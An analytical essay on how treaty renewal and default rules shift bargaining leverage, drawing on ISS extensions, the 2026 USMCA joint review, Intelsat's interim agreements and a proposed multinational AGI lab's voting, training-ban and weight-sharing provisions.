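One explanation is that Russia tried to use the threat of leaving and failed because its own station was late. In 2022, with Russia under new sanctions, its officials talked of ending cooperation and named a new Russian station as the alternative, but that station did not exist. The United States could also see the delays, so the threat resembled Arden's claim to have a harbour before it had built one. When the new station was delayed to 2028, Russia's departure from the ISS was postponed to that year too.

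The other explanation is that Russia was only following its usual procedures. SpaceNews reported in 2024 that officials attributed the 2028 limit to a Russian policy of extending the station four years at a time. Aviation Week's *Space Ops* attributed the later delay over 2030 to Russia's separate budget cycle. In September 2024, NASA OIG expected the next decision in 2026, in line with earlier practice, and it came in July 2026. NASA likewise used to certify the structure of its own segment about four years at a time. A space agency with no other station for its cosmonauts would also keep using the old one until the new one was ready, even if it wanted nothing from its partners.

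The dates fit both explanations, so Russia's behavior before each deadline is better evidence. A government using lapse as a threat has reason to state its demands and wait until the last moment, as Russia did with the grain deal, for which it published five conditions. With the station, Russia committed to 2028 about twenty months before the end of 2024, and to 2030 more than two years before the end of 2028. The real deadline in the second case was somewhat earlier, because NASA must decide in 2027 whether to begin bringing the station down as planned, but Russia did not hold out until then. It also announced no conditions comparable to those in the grain deal.

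The 2023 and 2026 extensions therefore look more like ordinary planning than failed bargaining. The 2022 statements are harder to classify. Rogozin's look like an attempt at pressure, while Borisov may have been describing a plan he expected to carry out. The extension to 2030 also breaks the four-year pattern, but 2030 was when the other partners planned to retire the station.

Russia's experience fits the outside-option principle better than the prediction that it would win 4 because the United States had more to lose. But this is a weak test, because Russia may never have seriously tried to exploit its position, and its own losses from lapse may have been as large as America's. Some of its gains could also be hidden in the prices of fuel and services.

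### Whether the station will outlast 2030

The station is still due to stop operating in 2030, although some American legislators want a later date. On 4 March 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill to keep the station operating until 2032 (SpacePolicyOnline 2026, *Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base*), but in June GAO still described 2030 as NASA's plan. In late October Roscosmos also gave 2030 as the end of the station's mission, but expected it to come down in 2031 or 2032, according to Profile's *Роскосмос назвал ориентировочные годы затопления МКС* (2026).

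The station could probably last longer. NASA officials told GAO they were confident its life could be extended to the late 2030s or 2040, although the cracks in the Russian tunnel remain and spare parts will become harder to find. The station costs NASA about $3 billion a year, and to extend its life, the partners would have to find more money and order more crew and cargo flights.

The main reason to extend is that the American replacement is late too. NASA wants to rent space on commercial stations and aims for a first crewed demonstration by 2030. GAO calculated that 2031 was more likely if the companies took as long as the average major NASA project, and that NASA might have enough money to support only one station. In October 2026 NASA asked companies for proposals (Houston Public Media 2026, *NASA is decommissioning the ISS*), while the companies complained of uncertainty about schedules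 and budgets (Aviation Week 2026, *Concerns Loom Amid Space Station Successor Program Delay*). In March NASA proposed, as one option, a government-owned core module that would first attach to the ISS and later fly on its own. The United States might then build its fallback on the ISS, as Russia plans to.

If both replacements remain unfinished in 2030, a short extension should suit both countries. Russia would have a particular reason to agree because its base module is not due until 2032. The bargaining could change if Russia completes its station on time and the American one slips further. Russia would then lose little by leaving while the United States still needed Russian engines, so a threat to leave would be much more credible than it was in 2022.

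## How the renewal rule changes who holds the leverage

The space station treaty has no end date, so it continues unless the partners end it. New START lapsed because it had an end date and the United States and Russia agreed on nothing to follow it. In each case, the drafters had decided years earlier what would happen if a later negotiation failed (the reversion point).

Suppose Arden and Belmar had agreed that the port treaty's terms would continue after the tenth year until both governments accepted new ones. Under the original treaty, Arden would get 13 million crowns a year in an equal split because of its new harbour. Under this rule, if Arden refuses new terms, it keeps its present 7 million and Belmar keeps 13 million. The harbour therefore gives Arden no leverage over Belmar unless Arden withdraws from the treaty.

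Drafters have other choices too. The United States, Mexico and Canada gave themselves ten years' warning before their trade agreement expires. The founders of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, agreed on interim terms that stayed in force until replaced.

### A treaty with a ten-year warning

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) on 1 July 2020. During the negotiations, the first Trump administration proposed a "sunset clause" under which the agreement would need renewing after five years. Canada and Mexico objected that this would make investment too uncertain, and the three countries settled on a 16-year term with a review after six years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026). No earlier American free trade agreement had such a clause.

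IELP Blog's *The U.S.-Mexico-Canada (AKA the New NAFTA) Trade Deal* reproduces Article 34.7, the renewal clause. The agreement ends on 1 July 2036 unless all three countries confirm that they want another 16 years. They had to hold a joint review by the sixth anniversary, and each head of government had to state in writing whether the country wished to extend. If all three had said yes, the extension would have been automatic, with another review within six years. If any country does not confirm, the three must hold a review every year until they extend the agreement or it expires. They can extend it at any time between reviews if all three confirm in writing.

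Each country is therefore a veto member, but refusing to renew at a review does not make the agreement lapse. Until 2036, the reversion point at every review is another year on the present terms. A government that refuses keeps all its rights under the agreement and can change its mind the next day, so its refusal is weak evidence of whether it would let the agreement lapse.

IELP Blog argued that the clause was unnecessary, since countries can review a trade agreement whenever they like. It also expected the first review to take place after Donald Trump had left office, and suggested that the three countries might use it to delete the clause. But Trump was president again when they met on 1 July 2026. Canada and Mexico supported a 16-year extension. The United States "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form", according to *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint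 Review* (2026), from the office of the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, advised companies that the agreement had not lapsed and its tariff preferences and dispute procedures still applied in full.

### What Washington asked for and what it was offered

Seven months earlier, Greer (2025) had explained to Congress the American approach in *Opening Statement for House Ways and Means and Senate Finance Committees*. He recalled that his predecessor, Robert Lighthizer, had wanted the review so that the United States would never again have "permanently given away its economic leverage". Greer said he would recommend renewal only if the other two countries resolved a list of American complaints. The table lists the main complaints and the steps each country had taken by then.

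| | Main American demands | Steps taken by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | More access for American dairy products, changes to laws on online streaming and news, and an end to provincial bans on American alcohol | Dropped a tax on digital services and lifted retaliatory tariffs on over $20 billion of American exports |
| Mexico | Less content from outside North America, stricter enforcement of labour and environmental law, and changes to energy policy | Reformed intellectual property rules, strengthened its ban on goods made with forced labour, and moved towards higher tariffs on over 1,400 products from countries such as China |
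| Both | Stricter rules on how much of a product must come from North America, and closer alignment on tariffs, export controls and investment screening | Expressed interest in acting on economic security |

These are substantial steps, and both countries took them before the United States refused to renew. Greer said that Washington and Mexico City had worked through dozens of specific issues so that each could "put their best foot forward" at the review, so the approaching date probably helped bring about these steps. But Trump had also imposed tariffs on both countries in February 2025, and either country might have made the same concessions to get those tariffs reduced.

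After the refusal, the United States continued to negotiate with each country separately. By the end of July it had held three rounds with Mexico, the last covering steel, vehicles, labour and agriculture, according to USTR's *Joint Statement from Ambassador Jamieson Greer and Mexican Secretary of Economy* (2026). As of 1 July it had not yet begun detailed talks with Canada.

### A distant lapse and an immediate tariff

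A lapse in 2036 should worry a government much less than a tariff next month. Suppose losing the agreement would cost Canada 10 a year, and its government counts only losses in the next four years. Expiry in 2036 would then count for nothing. If the United States gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal now, Canada would lose 35, so a one-in-ten chance of withdrawal means an expected loss of 3.5. A tariff costing 2 a year from today would cost Canada 8. The figures are invented, but the tariff should still rank first and expiry last for any government that has a short horizon and thinks withdrawal unlikely.

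The threat of expiry is also hard to make credible so early. The president elected in 2032 will be in office when the treaty is due to expire on 1 July 2036, and nobody in Washington today can commit that person to letting it lapse.

Companies plan further ahead than governments. A car factory that opened in July 2028 and ran for twenty years would spend eight of them under the agreement and twelve after it expired. Marroquin Bitar, in *The United States Has Opted Not to Extend the USMCA*, expects the damage to show up more as unbuilt plants than as a sudden decline. The prospect of a lapse can therefore hurt Canada and Mexico long before the agreement expires, although the loss builds slowly and is hard to see.

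The tariffs came much faster. On 20 July, less than three weeks after the review, Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on nearly $20 billion of Canadian imports a year. It applied even to goods that met the agreement's rules, according to *President Trump Imposes New 50% Tariffs on Certain Canadian Imports* (2026). CSIS's *Understanding President Trump’s New Tariffs on Canadian Imports* lists the White House's three reasons: the removal of American alcohol from provincial shops, Canadian tariffs and quotas on American cars, and restrictions on American dairy products.

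Trump delayed the tariffs by a few days while negotiators worked on a tentative deal. On 20 August the Canadian premiers agreed to restock American alcohol, and the trade minister, Dominic LeBlanc, said the two sides were very close, according to CTV News' *‘We’re very close’* (2026). The talks collapsed the following evening. Semmel and Braverman (2026), in *Fifty Percent Section 338 Tariffs on Many Canadian Goods Effective August 22*, report that the tariffs took effect the next day and that Canada planned to retaliate from 8 September.

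Provincial alcohol bans had been on Greer's list since December, but the premiers gave way on them two days before a tariff took effect, not in the weeks before the joint review. This is the best evidence that tariffs exerted more pressure than the prospect of a lapse in 2036. But tariffs did not always work. Prime Minister Mark Carney said Canada left the August talks because Washington wanted to limit Canada's trade deals with other countries, threatened protections for Canadian language and culture, and insisted on keeping steep tariffs on some vehicles. *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival, 2026) reported that Greer disputed parts of this account, including the importance of the language rules.

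The Congressional Research Service describes these tariffs as separate from the agreement, since the president imposed them under American trade laws. The United States can therefore reduce the agreement's value to Canada without ending it. But doing so also weakens the American threat to end it. If the agreement is worth 10 units a year to Canada and the tariffs take away 4, ending the agreement would take away only the other 6. Russia similarly weakened its own bargaining position when it refused inspections under New START.

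Withdrawal is a more immediate threat than expiry, but the review clause did not create it, since NAFTA also let a member leave after six months' notice. Kellie Meiman Hock, a trade specialist writing alongside Marroquin Bitar, expects American officials to keep threatening withdrawal but thinks it unlikely, because the economic damage would be devastating. Canada and Mexico supply a third of the inputs that American manufacturers import, and they bought $960 billion of American goods and services in 2024, according to Greer. The threat is still somewhat useful, because Trump has often said he does not care about the agreement, and even a small chance of a very large loss is worth some concessions to avoid.

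### Where the talks stood in December 2026

By early December the three governments were discussing interim deals on tariffs, and the likely occasion for a deal was the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Canadian officials saw the summit as a "prime opportunity" to reach a preliminary agreement (Percival 2026, *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*). Canada also faced a deadline of 1 January, when Trump had threatened to raise the tariff on its vehicles from 25 to 50 per cent.

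Canada had lowered its aims by then. Its chief negotiator, Janice Charette, told members of parliament in November that the Americans had shown no willingness to return to fully tariff-free trade. She wanted the lowest possible tariffs on the fewest products. LeBlanc also accepted that an interim deal would probably leave some tariffs on cars, steel, aluminium and lumber, but said Canada would negotiate into January or February to avoid a bad deal.

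Canada had some reason to wait, because the Democrats were about to take control of Congress and had called ending the trade war with Canada a priority. Russia also waited for an American election in 2020, but New START remained in force meanwhile. Waiting harms Canada much more. Jean Charest, a former premier of Quebec who advises Carney, warned that some industrial companies would not survive another three months of 50 per cent tariffs (Percival, 2026, *Trump administration signals opening for Canada trade deal*).

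Mexico appeared closer to an agreement. El Financiero's *Sheinbaum y Trump firmarían acuerdo provisional en cumbre del T-MEC* (2026) reported that the two presidents were expected to sign a provisional deal at the summit, with lower American tariffs on steel and vehicles. President Claudia Sheinbaum said on 4 December that this deal was separate from the review and would not replace the trade agreement (Mejía, *Acuerdo que se firmará con EU en el G-20 es sobre aranceles*, 2026). Greer thought the summit might even produce an interim deal among all three countries, but warned that technical work might remain, according to EconoTimes' *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (2026).

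None of these deals would extend the agreement beyond 2036. Five months after the refusal, Canada and Mexico were bargaining mainly for relief from tariffs that the United States could have imposed even without a review clause. The refusal probably strengthened the American position by adding to the uncertainty, but it is hard to find a concession that either country made solely because the agreement would expire in 2036.

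### Whether a sunset clause binds the state that wanted it

Jon Johnson, who had advised the Canadian government in the original NAFTA negotiations, argued that a sunset clause would hurt the United States too. *Would the US Not be Worse Off with a NAFTA Sunset Clause?* (Johnson, 2018) addressed American legislators who supported the proposed five-year clause. Under NAFTA, he pointed out, the United States could give notice that it intended to withdraw and then negotiate for as long as it liked. The notice put pressure on Canada and Mexico, but the agreement stayed in force until the United States left.

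A five-year sunset clause would have taken away this freedom. On the last day, the United States would have had to choose between extending the agreement unchanged and losing it. To replace it, the United States would have had to negotiate a new agreement, for which the president needed authority from Congress, and the law that gave him that authority was due to expire in 2021. Johnson thought even Britain's position in leaving the European Union was better, because Britain had two years to negotiate after giving notice.

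Johnson made the choice sound starker than it was, since Washington could have demanded changes well before the last day. But he was right that an expiry date applies equally to every member, including the one that asked for it. If the United States valued the agreement more than it admitted, it would have faced the same danger on the last day as Canada and Mexico.

The final clause removed most of this danger. The United States can refuse to renew every year until 2036 while keeping the agreement, and it can still announce a withdrawal if it wants a nearer deadline. Johnson's objection would apply again in early 2036 if the three countries still had no deal. The law he mentioned did expire in 2021, and Congress has not renewed it, so legislators could delay or amend any replacement agreement that needed their approval.

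One reply to Johnson is that the United States gains from uncertainty even if the agreement never lapses. A company that wants to sell cars to Americans can avoid the risk of future tariffs by building its factory in the United States. That risk is a much weaker reason to build in Canada, because the Canadian market is far smaller. Charest warned in November that Canadian companies were considering moving to the United States, but they wanted to escape tariffs already in force, not a lapse in ten years.

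Juan Carlos Baker, a former Mexican deputy trade minister, also writing with Marroquin Bitar, argues that uncertainty hurts Americans too, because their factories and farms depend on suppliers and customers across the border. Between a quarter and a third of the value of American imports from Canada and Mexico comes from American parts and materials, so suppliers in Ohio lose a potential customer when a company decides not to build a factory in Ontario.

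The two arguments are compatible. Suppose uncertainty keeps 10 units of investment out of Canada and Mexico, and 4 of them go to the United States instead. If American suppliers lose 3 units of business as a result, the United States gains 1 while North America as a whole loses. If they lose 5, the refusal hurts the United States too. In both cases Canada and Mexico lose more, which gives the United States some leverage as long as it is willing to bear its share of the cost. Baker expects American businesses to press for a settlement if the uncertainty begins to delay their investments.

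### Interim terms at Intelsat

Intelsat's founders set no end date for their first agreement. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts their history and suggests the organisation as a model for a joint AI lab. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a global communications satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to own and run the system together.

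The United States was in a very strong position in 1964 because it had the technology and the money to build a system alone, and COMSAT had already ordered the first satellite. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that their technology was not good enough. The interim terms reflected this imbalance. COMSAT managed the system, and each member's share of the votes depended on how much it was expected to use the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. That share would fall as new countries joined, but never below 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass without American consent.

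The other members had some protection, because fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States also needed some European support. But the drafters had again decided in advance what would follow a failure to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay a budget for two months, but could not block it if the other three sided with the United States.

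The other members accepted these terms partly because they were interim. In return for the quick agreement it wanted, the United States promised to negotiate definitive terms later, and both sides expected those terms to be less favourable to the United States. It had to convene the talks, and the new terms had to let every member contribute to policy.

The talks began in Washington in February 1969 and took far longer than those for the first agreement. A preparatory committee spent the rest of that year reducing the number of rival proposals. Japan and Australia put forward a compromise in 1970, and a working group turned it into a draft. The members agreed on a text in May 1971, and by December 1972 two-thirds of them had signed. The definitive agreements took effect in February 1973.

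Meanwhile, the members went on using the interim terms, so the reversion point in practice was continuation. Because the talks succeeded, the members never tested how long the interim terms could have lasted without a replacement. The delay favoured the United States, which kept its majority of the votes for the four years between the opening of the talks and the new agreements. The table compares the two sets of terms.

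| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 60.1 per cent at first, never below 50.5 | No more than 40 per cent, however much it used the system |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |

The United States gave up a lot, even if continuation favoured it, partly because it had promised to and partly because the existing terms were worth less to it if the other members resented them. Washington had created Intelsat largely to win influence during the Cold War, especially in developing countries, and a system that its partners regarded as an American monopoly would not have served that purpose. The other members also had some leverage under any renewal rule, because the satellites needed ground stations in their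 countries, which they had to build or at least permit.

An expiry date might not have helped the Europeans either. They disliked the interim terms, but if their technology was still well behind in 1969, losing the satellites in a lapse would have been worse for them. The United States, which was content with the terms, could more easily have carried on alone.

### What changes when continuation replaces lapse

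The effect of the rule can be calculated for the port treaty. Let V again be the yearly value of the treaty, x Arden's present share, and a and b the lapse values of Arden and Belmar. If refusal leads to lapse and the two states split the surplus equally, Arden's share rises above its present one by

½[(a − x) + (V − x − b)].

The first bracket is what Arden would gain from lapse compared with the present terms, and the second is what Belmar would lose. With Arden's harbour, these are 1 million and 11 million, so Arden gains 6 million a year. If refusal instead leaves the present terms in force, and those terms already use the port as well as possible, Arden gains nothing because Belmar can decline to discuss new terms.

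When a treaty continues by default instead of lapsing, leverage therefore moves from members that prefer lapse to members that prefer the present terms. Those members can now refuse improvements until the others offer something in return. Suppose that deepening the channel would raise the port's income from 20 million to 26 million a year, after the cost of the work, and that both governments must consent. If they split the gains from agreement equally, they would divide the income as follows.

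| If they do not agree | Arden's share | Belmar's share |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty lapses | 16 | 10 |
| The present terms continue | 10 | 16 |

The two parties deepen the channel under either rule, and the port earns the same. But the rule determines which of them gets the extra 6 million a year, so each has reason to fight over the rule when they draft the treaty. If neither knows then who will later have the better alternative, they may agree more easily.

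Continuing a treaty protects a member that likes its terms only if the others cannot replace those terms without its consent. At Intelsat's final conference, a two-thirds majority could amend the parts of the text that remained open. If a two-thirds vote could replace a treaty's existing terms, a member that liked them would need more than a third of the votes to keep them.

The right to withdraw can also undo the protection. If Arden can leave the port treaty on six months' notice, Belmar still faces losing the port, only half a year later. Arden may hesitate because withdrawing is more visible than letting the treaty expire, but once Belmar believes Arden will leave, the harbour gives Arden most of its old leverage. Drafters who want continuation to protect Belmar must therefore also make withdrawal slow or expensive, and Arden may then ask for a larger share before it signs.

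## Which members of a joint AI lab could afford lapse

No group of states has founded a joint AI lab, so any estimate of its members' leverage at renewal has to start from a plan. The most concrete plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which the philosopher William MacAskill published with Forethought in January 2026. It includes a draft treaty in plain English, and MacAskill warned that many of the plan's details were probably wrong. The lab would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The lab would then build superintelligence.

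### Nine founders and a training ban

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join. Taiwan and China could both buy a stake later.

The United States would own 52 per cent of the lab, and the other eight founders would own 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing, meaning those that agree not to train their own frontier models, would hold 10 per cent. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies would have none.

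Members would also accept a ban on using more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model without the lab's approval. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40 per cent of its top speed, so 100,000 of them would need more than nine months to reach the limit. The ban would stop only very large training runs.

Half of the lab's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states. A company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would develop the models under contract. MacAskill adds two safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the results. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and unlocking them would require the consent of six of the nine founders.

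Shamir's secret sharing, a standard technique, could enforce that last rule. It hides the key on a random polynomial curve of degree five and gives each founder one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, while any five are consistent with every possible key.

### Who could block new terms

MacAskill gives two versions of the rule for major decisions, including treaty amendments. His summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, while the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. The table shows who could block a decision under each version if the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes and every share carries a vote.

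| Who refuses | Share of votes | Draft treaty: two-thirds of votes | Summary: two-thirds of votes and six founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 52% | Blocks | Blocks |
| One other founder | 1.9% | Cannot block | Cannot block |
| Four other founders | 7.5% | Cannot block | Block |
| All eight other founders | 15% | Cannot block | Block |
| All the non-founders | 33% | Cannot block | Cannot block |

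The United States is the only founder with a veto of its own under both versions. Under the summary's rule, the four chip-supply states could block new terms together, and so could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Under the draft treaty, even all eight would need more than 18 per cent of the votes from non-founders. The non-founders fall a third of a percentage point short of blocking alone, so they would need only one founder to join them.

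The draft treaty's rule offers even less protection if companies buy many of the shares. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes, and the United States would hold 67.5 per cent of those. It could then amend the treaty alone, unless the rule also counted non-voting shares.

An extension may not be a major decision. MacAskill does not include it in his list of major decisions, and a simple majority settles everything not on the list. The United States might therefore be able to keep the present terms in force by itself, but it would need other countries' support for new terms.

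### A deadline with nothing after it

MacAskill calls the treaty an interim arrangement. The members would make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when AGI had arrived, so a member that wanted to renegotiate early would have reason to press the committee for an early decision.

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) favour a temporary arrangement because the first project to build AGI might become powerful enough to govern the world in practice, and designing a good government for that is very hard. People should do it better after more thought and with AGI to help them. But by then some members may be able to do without the others, who will have to bargain with them.

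MacAskill does not say what would apply if the members missed the deadline, and his draft has no withdrawal clause, so general treaty law would have to supply the rules. Helfer counts at least thirteen articles of the Vienna Convention that apply when states have written no rules for ending a treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes the most relevant ones. A treaty can end under its own provisions or with the consent of all the parties. A party can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. That would be hard to argue about AGI, because the treaty was written to build it.

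A member that wanted to keep the lab could argue that nothing in the treaty ends it. One that wanted to leave could reply that the founders would not have called the treaty interim and set a deadline if they had meant it to last indefinitely. Intelsat's members kept using their interim terms until they had new ones. The lab's members might not agree to do the same, since each would favour the reading that gave it more leverage.

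### What each kind of member would have after a lapse

The United States would gain the most if the training ban ended. In May 2025 it had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Dror Poleg's chart, based on Epoch's data up to August 2026, shows that the two countries have nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. The lab's contractor would probably be American, so the people who knew how to build the next model would already be in the United States.

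If the treaty lapsed, the United States would also lose its partners' money, but estimates of how much that matters differ enormously. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, of which the other investors would pay more than $400 billion. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects only $6.6 billion for a leading run in 2028 and $20.6 billion for the computers. If the lower estimates are right, the United States hardly needs the money, since its companies were expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Its partners' researchers and their promises to supply chips might be harder to replace.

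The American lead over China is also short, at about seven months by Finke's estimate. If the lab's combined resources had lengthened that lead, the United States would lose some of it if the treaty lapsed.

If the treaty lapsed, states that host the lab's other data centres would have the buildings, but perhaps not much else. They could not unlock the weights without five other founders, and another founder could use a kill switch. The chips would also need replacing within a few years. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that host governments could seize data centres as a last resort if the United States broke its promises. Seizure would hurt the United States but do much less to give the host a working AI programme.

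The other members need what the chip-supply states provide. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. MacAskill suggests that such states could threaten to stop supplying the United States, or to supply China instead. But Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Taiwan would not be a founder. An embargo on new machines would also take years to have its full effect, because the United States would keep its existing chips and TSMC would keep its existing machines.

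Control over chips also works in Washington's favour. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and could similarly restrict sales to former partners. MacAskill's draft lets every member buy frontier chips, and a lapse would end that right.

A state with a national programme close behind the leader would have a much better fallback, but none of the other eight founders has such a programme. China would be the exception if it joined. In October 2025, according to Abecassis and colleagues, large computing clusters had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7 combined. Even if China bought the whole 23 per cent on offer, it could not block a major decision alone, but it could credibly threaten to leave.

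The training ban would weaken any such programme while the treaty lasted. A member that obeyed it would reach the deadline with data centres and skilled staff but without recent experience of training the largest models. This gives members a reason to prepare in secret or just below the threshold, which is a form of the hold-up problem. Being only a few months behind might also be little help by then. MacAskill and Hadshar think that if AI systems speed up AI research enough, the first project could gain an advantage nobody else could overcome.

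Canada, Australia and New Zealand have neither a leading programme nor a vital part of the chip supply. After a lapse, they could buy access to American models or use downloadable ones. In late 2025, some downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by only about three months in certain capabilities, according to Abecassis and colleagues, so many businesses might lose little at first. But a foreign supplier could cut off access to a closed model, and governments might stop companies from releasing the weights of dangerous models.

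These states could also join another group. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that together middle powers can keep some technological independence. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European lab that would also admit Canada and would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Canada already has an AI alliance with Germany, described in Hogg's *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (2026). The Netherlands could also join the European lab, so the value of lapse to either Canada or the Netherlands depends partly on the other's plans.

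Canada's other fallback would be a new arrangement with the United States. In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led AI alliance to the G7 leaders. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada was in favour but the meeting produced nothing binding. This fallback would be weak in talks with the United States, which could threaten to withhold it.

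### A member that wants development to stop

A government that wants the lab to close because it thinks superintelligence too dangerous to build may still be poorly placed to accept a lapse. The treaty that creates the lab also contains the training ban, and if both end together, every member is free to start a national programme.

Suppose a member government values a complete stop at 10, a cautious joint lab at 4 and a race between national programmes at −20. If lapse leads to a race with probability p and to a complete stop otherwise, its expected value is 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p. The government would prefer lapse to the joint lab only if p were below 20 per cent. With China a few months behind the United States, few governments would put the chance of a race that low, so the other members would have good reason to doubt this government's threat to let the treaty lapse.

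If the ban stayed in force after the lab closed, the same government would prefer to end the joint work. It could then demand stricter safety rules as a condition of renewal, if it had enough votes to block renewal. Its bargaining position would still depend on how well the ban worked. Finke points out that a limit on computing power does not stop progress, because developers can improve their data and algorithms. States outside the treaty could also keep training models. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which advocates a halt to superintelligence, argues that a coalition could deter them if it controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. The nine founders would need Taiwan's help to gain that control.

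### One renewal under three defaults

To see how much the default matters, suppose the lab has three members and is worth 100 a year to them in money, security and influence. The current terms give 55 to the United States, 25 to the Netherlands and 20 to Canada. All three must sign any new terms, and they split the bargaining surplus equally.

If the treaty lapses in full, the United States has a national programme worth 70, the Netherlands has chip machines and data centres worth 26, and Canada has access to other countries' AI worth 16. A race then lowers each value by 12, which leaves lapse values of 58, 14 and 4.

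If the joint work ends but the ban stays, there is no race. The United States cannot train frontier models, because it has promised not to do so without the approval of a lab that no longer exists, so its fallback is worth only 22. The Netherlands sells fewer machines, and its fallback is worth 16. Canada's is worth 8.

| What applies without agreement | Fallbacks (US, Netherlands, Canada) | Shares after renewal | Change from present terms |
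|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty lapses in full | 58, 14, 4 | 66, 22, 12 | +11, −3, −8 |
| The present terms continue | 55, 25, 20 | 55, 25, 20 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Joint work ends but the ban stays | 22, 16, 8 | 40, 34, 26 | −15, +9, +6 |

The United States has the same chips, companies and researchers in every row. It gains 11 if a failure to agree would free it from the ban, and loses 15 if the ban would still bind it. The Netherlands and Canada should therefore care a great deal about whether the ban is in the same treaty as the lab. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), an earlier proposal, also combined the two by making one lab the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

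The Dutch result is much less robust than the American and Canadian ones. Under full lapse, the American gain disappears only if the American fallback is worth 41.5 or less instead of 58, and Canada's loss disappears only if its fallback is worth 16 instead of 4. The Netherlands would start to gain if its fallback were worth just over 18.5 instead of 14, and a good offer from a European lab might raise it that much.

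The last row depends on whether the United States would obey the ban. Its share rises steadily with the chance that it would ignore the ban, from 40 at zero to 66 at certainty, where the result is the same as under full lapse. It would get its present 55 if that chance were about 58 per cent. Drafters who rely on a surviving ban therefore need some way to enforce it after the lab has closed.

The American gain also depends on whether the members could keep negotiating after a lapse. If starting a national programme meant leaving the talks for good, the United States would get 58 instead of 66 under the outside-option principle, a gain of only 3 over its present terms.

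Canada's position could be worse than the table suggests, because it has no veto under either of MacAskill's voting rules. If the others renewed without it, Canada might receive only what the plan gives any country in good standing, which is restricted access to the lab's models and a part of the reserved shares. With about 190 such countries, that part would be roughly 0.05 per cent of the lab, compared with nearly 1.9 per cent as a founder.

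### Whether the strongest member always has the leverage

In the example, the member with the most advanced AI gets its way at renewal only under full lapse, and even then the other members might have ways to make its fallback worse.

Suppose the Netherlands can convincingly threaten to stop supplying chip machines after a lapse. This would lower the American fallback by 21 to 37 and the Dutch fallback by 6 to 8, while Canada's would stay at 4. An equal split of the surplus then gives the United States 54, the Netherlands 25 and Canada 21. The threat wipes out the American gain and raises the Dutch share from 22 to 25, but Canada's share rises more, from 12 to 21, although Canada has threatened nobody. Chip-supply states might therefore want something from the other members before they risk confronting Washington.

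The United States may also doubt that the Dutch would carry out a threat if doing so meant losing nearly half of their own fallback. MacAskill argues that threats against the United States need not be very credible when its partners are asking for little. The earlier calculation about bluffing supports him. If the United States would lose 21 from the threatened action and its partners want a concession worth 2, it should concede whenever it thinks the threat is more than about 10 per cent likely to be sincere. But his argument is about persuading the United States to join a lab it would largely control, and at renewal its partners might want much more.

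Shared control of the weights could give the smaller founders leverage without an embargo. If the treaty lapsed, each founder would still have its part of the key. Any four could refuse to help, and the United States would then have to train a replacement. If that lowered the American fallback by 9, the shares after renewal would be 60, 25 and 15 instead of 66, 22 and 12. But the replacement might take only months, since the United States would have most of the chips and the contractor would know how it built the original.

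The lock is also weak in practice, because the American data centres would need usable weights in memory every day to run the model at any reasonable speed. A government that expected a lapse could try to copy the weights first, or disable the kill switches, and the founders would have to discover this in time to respond.

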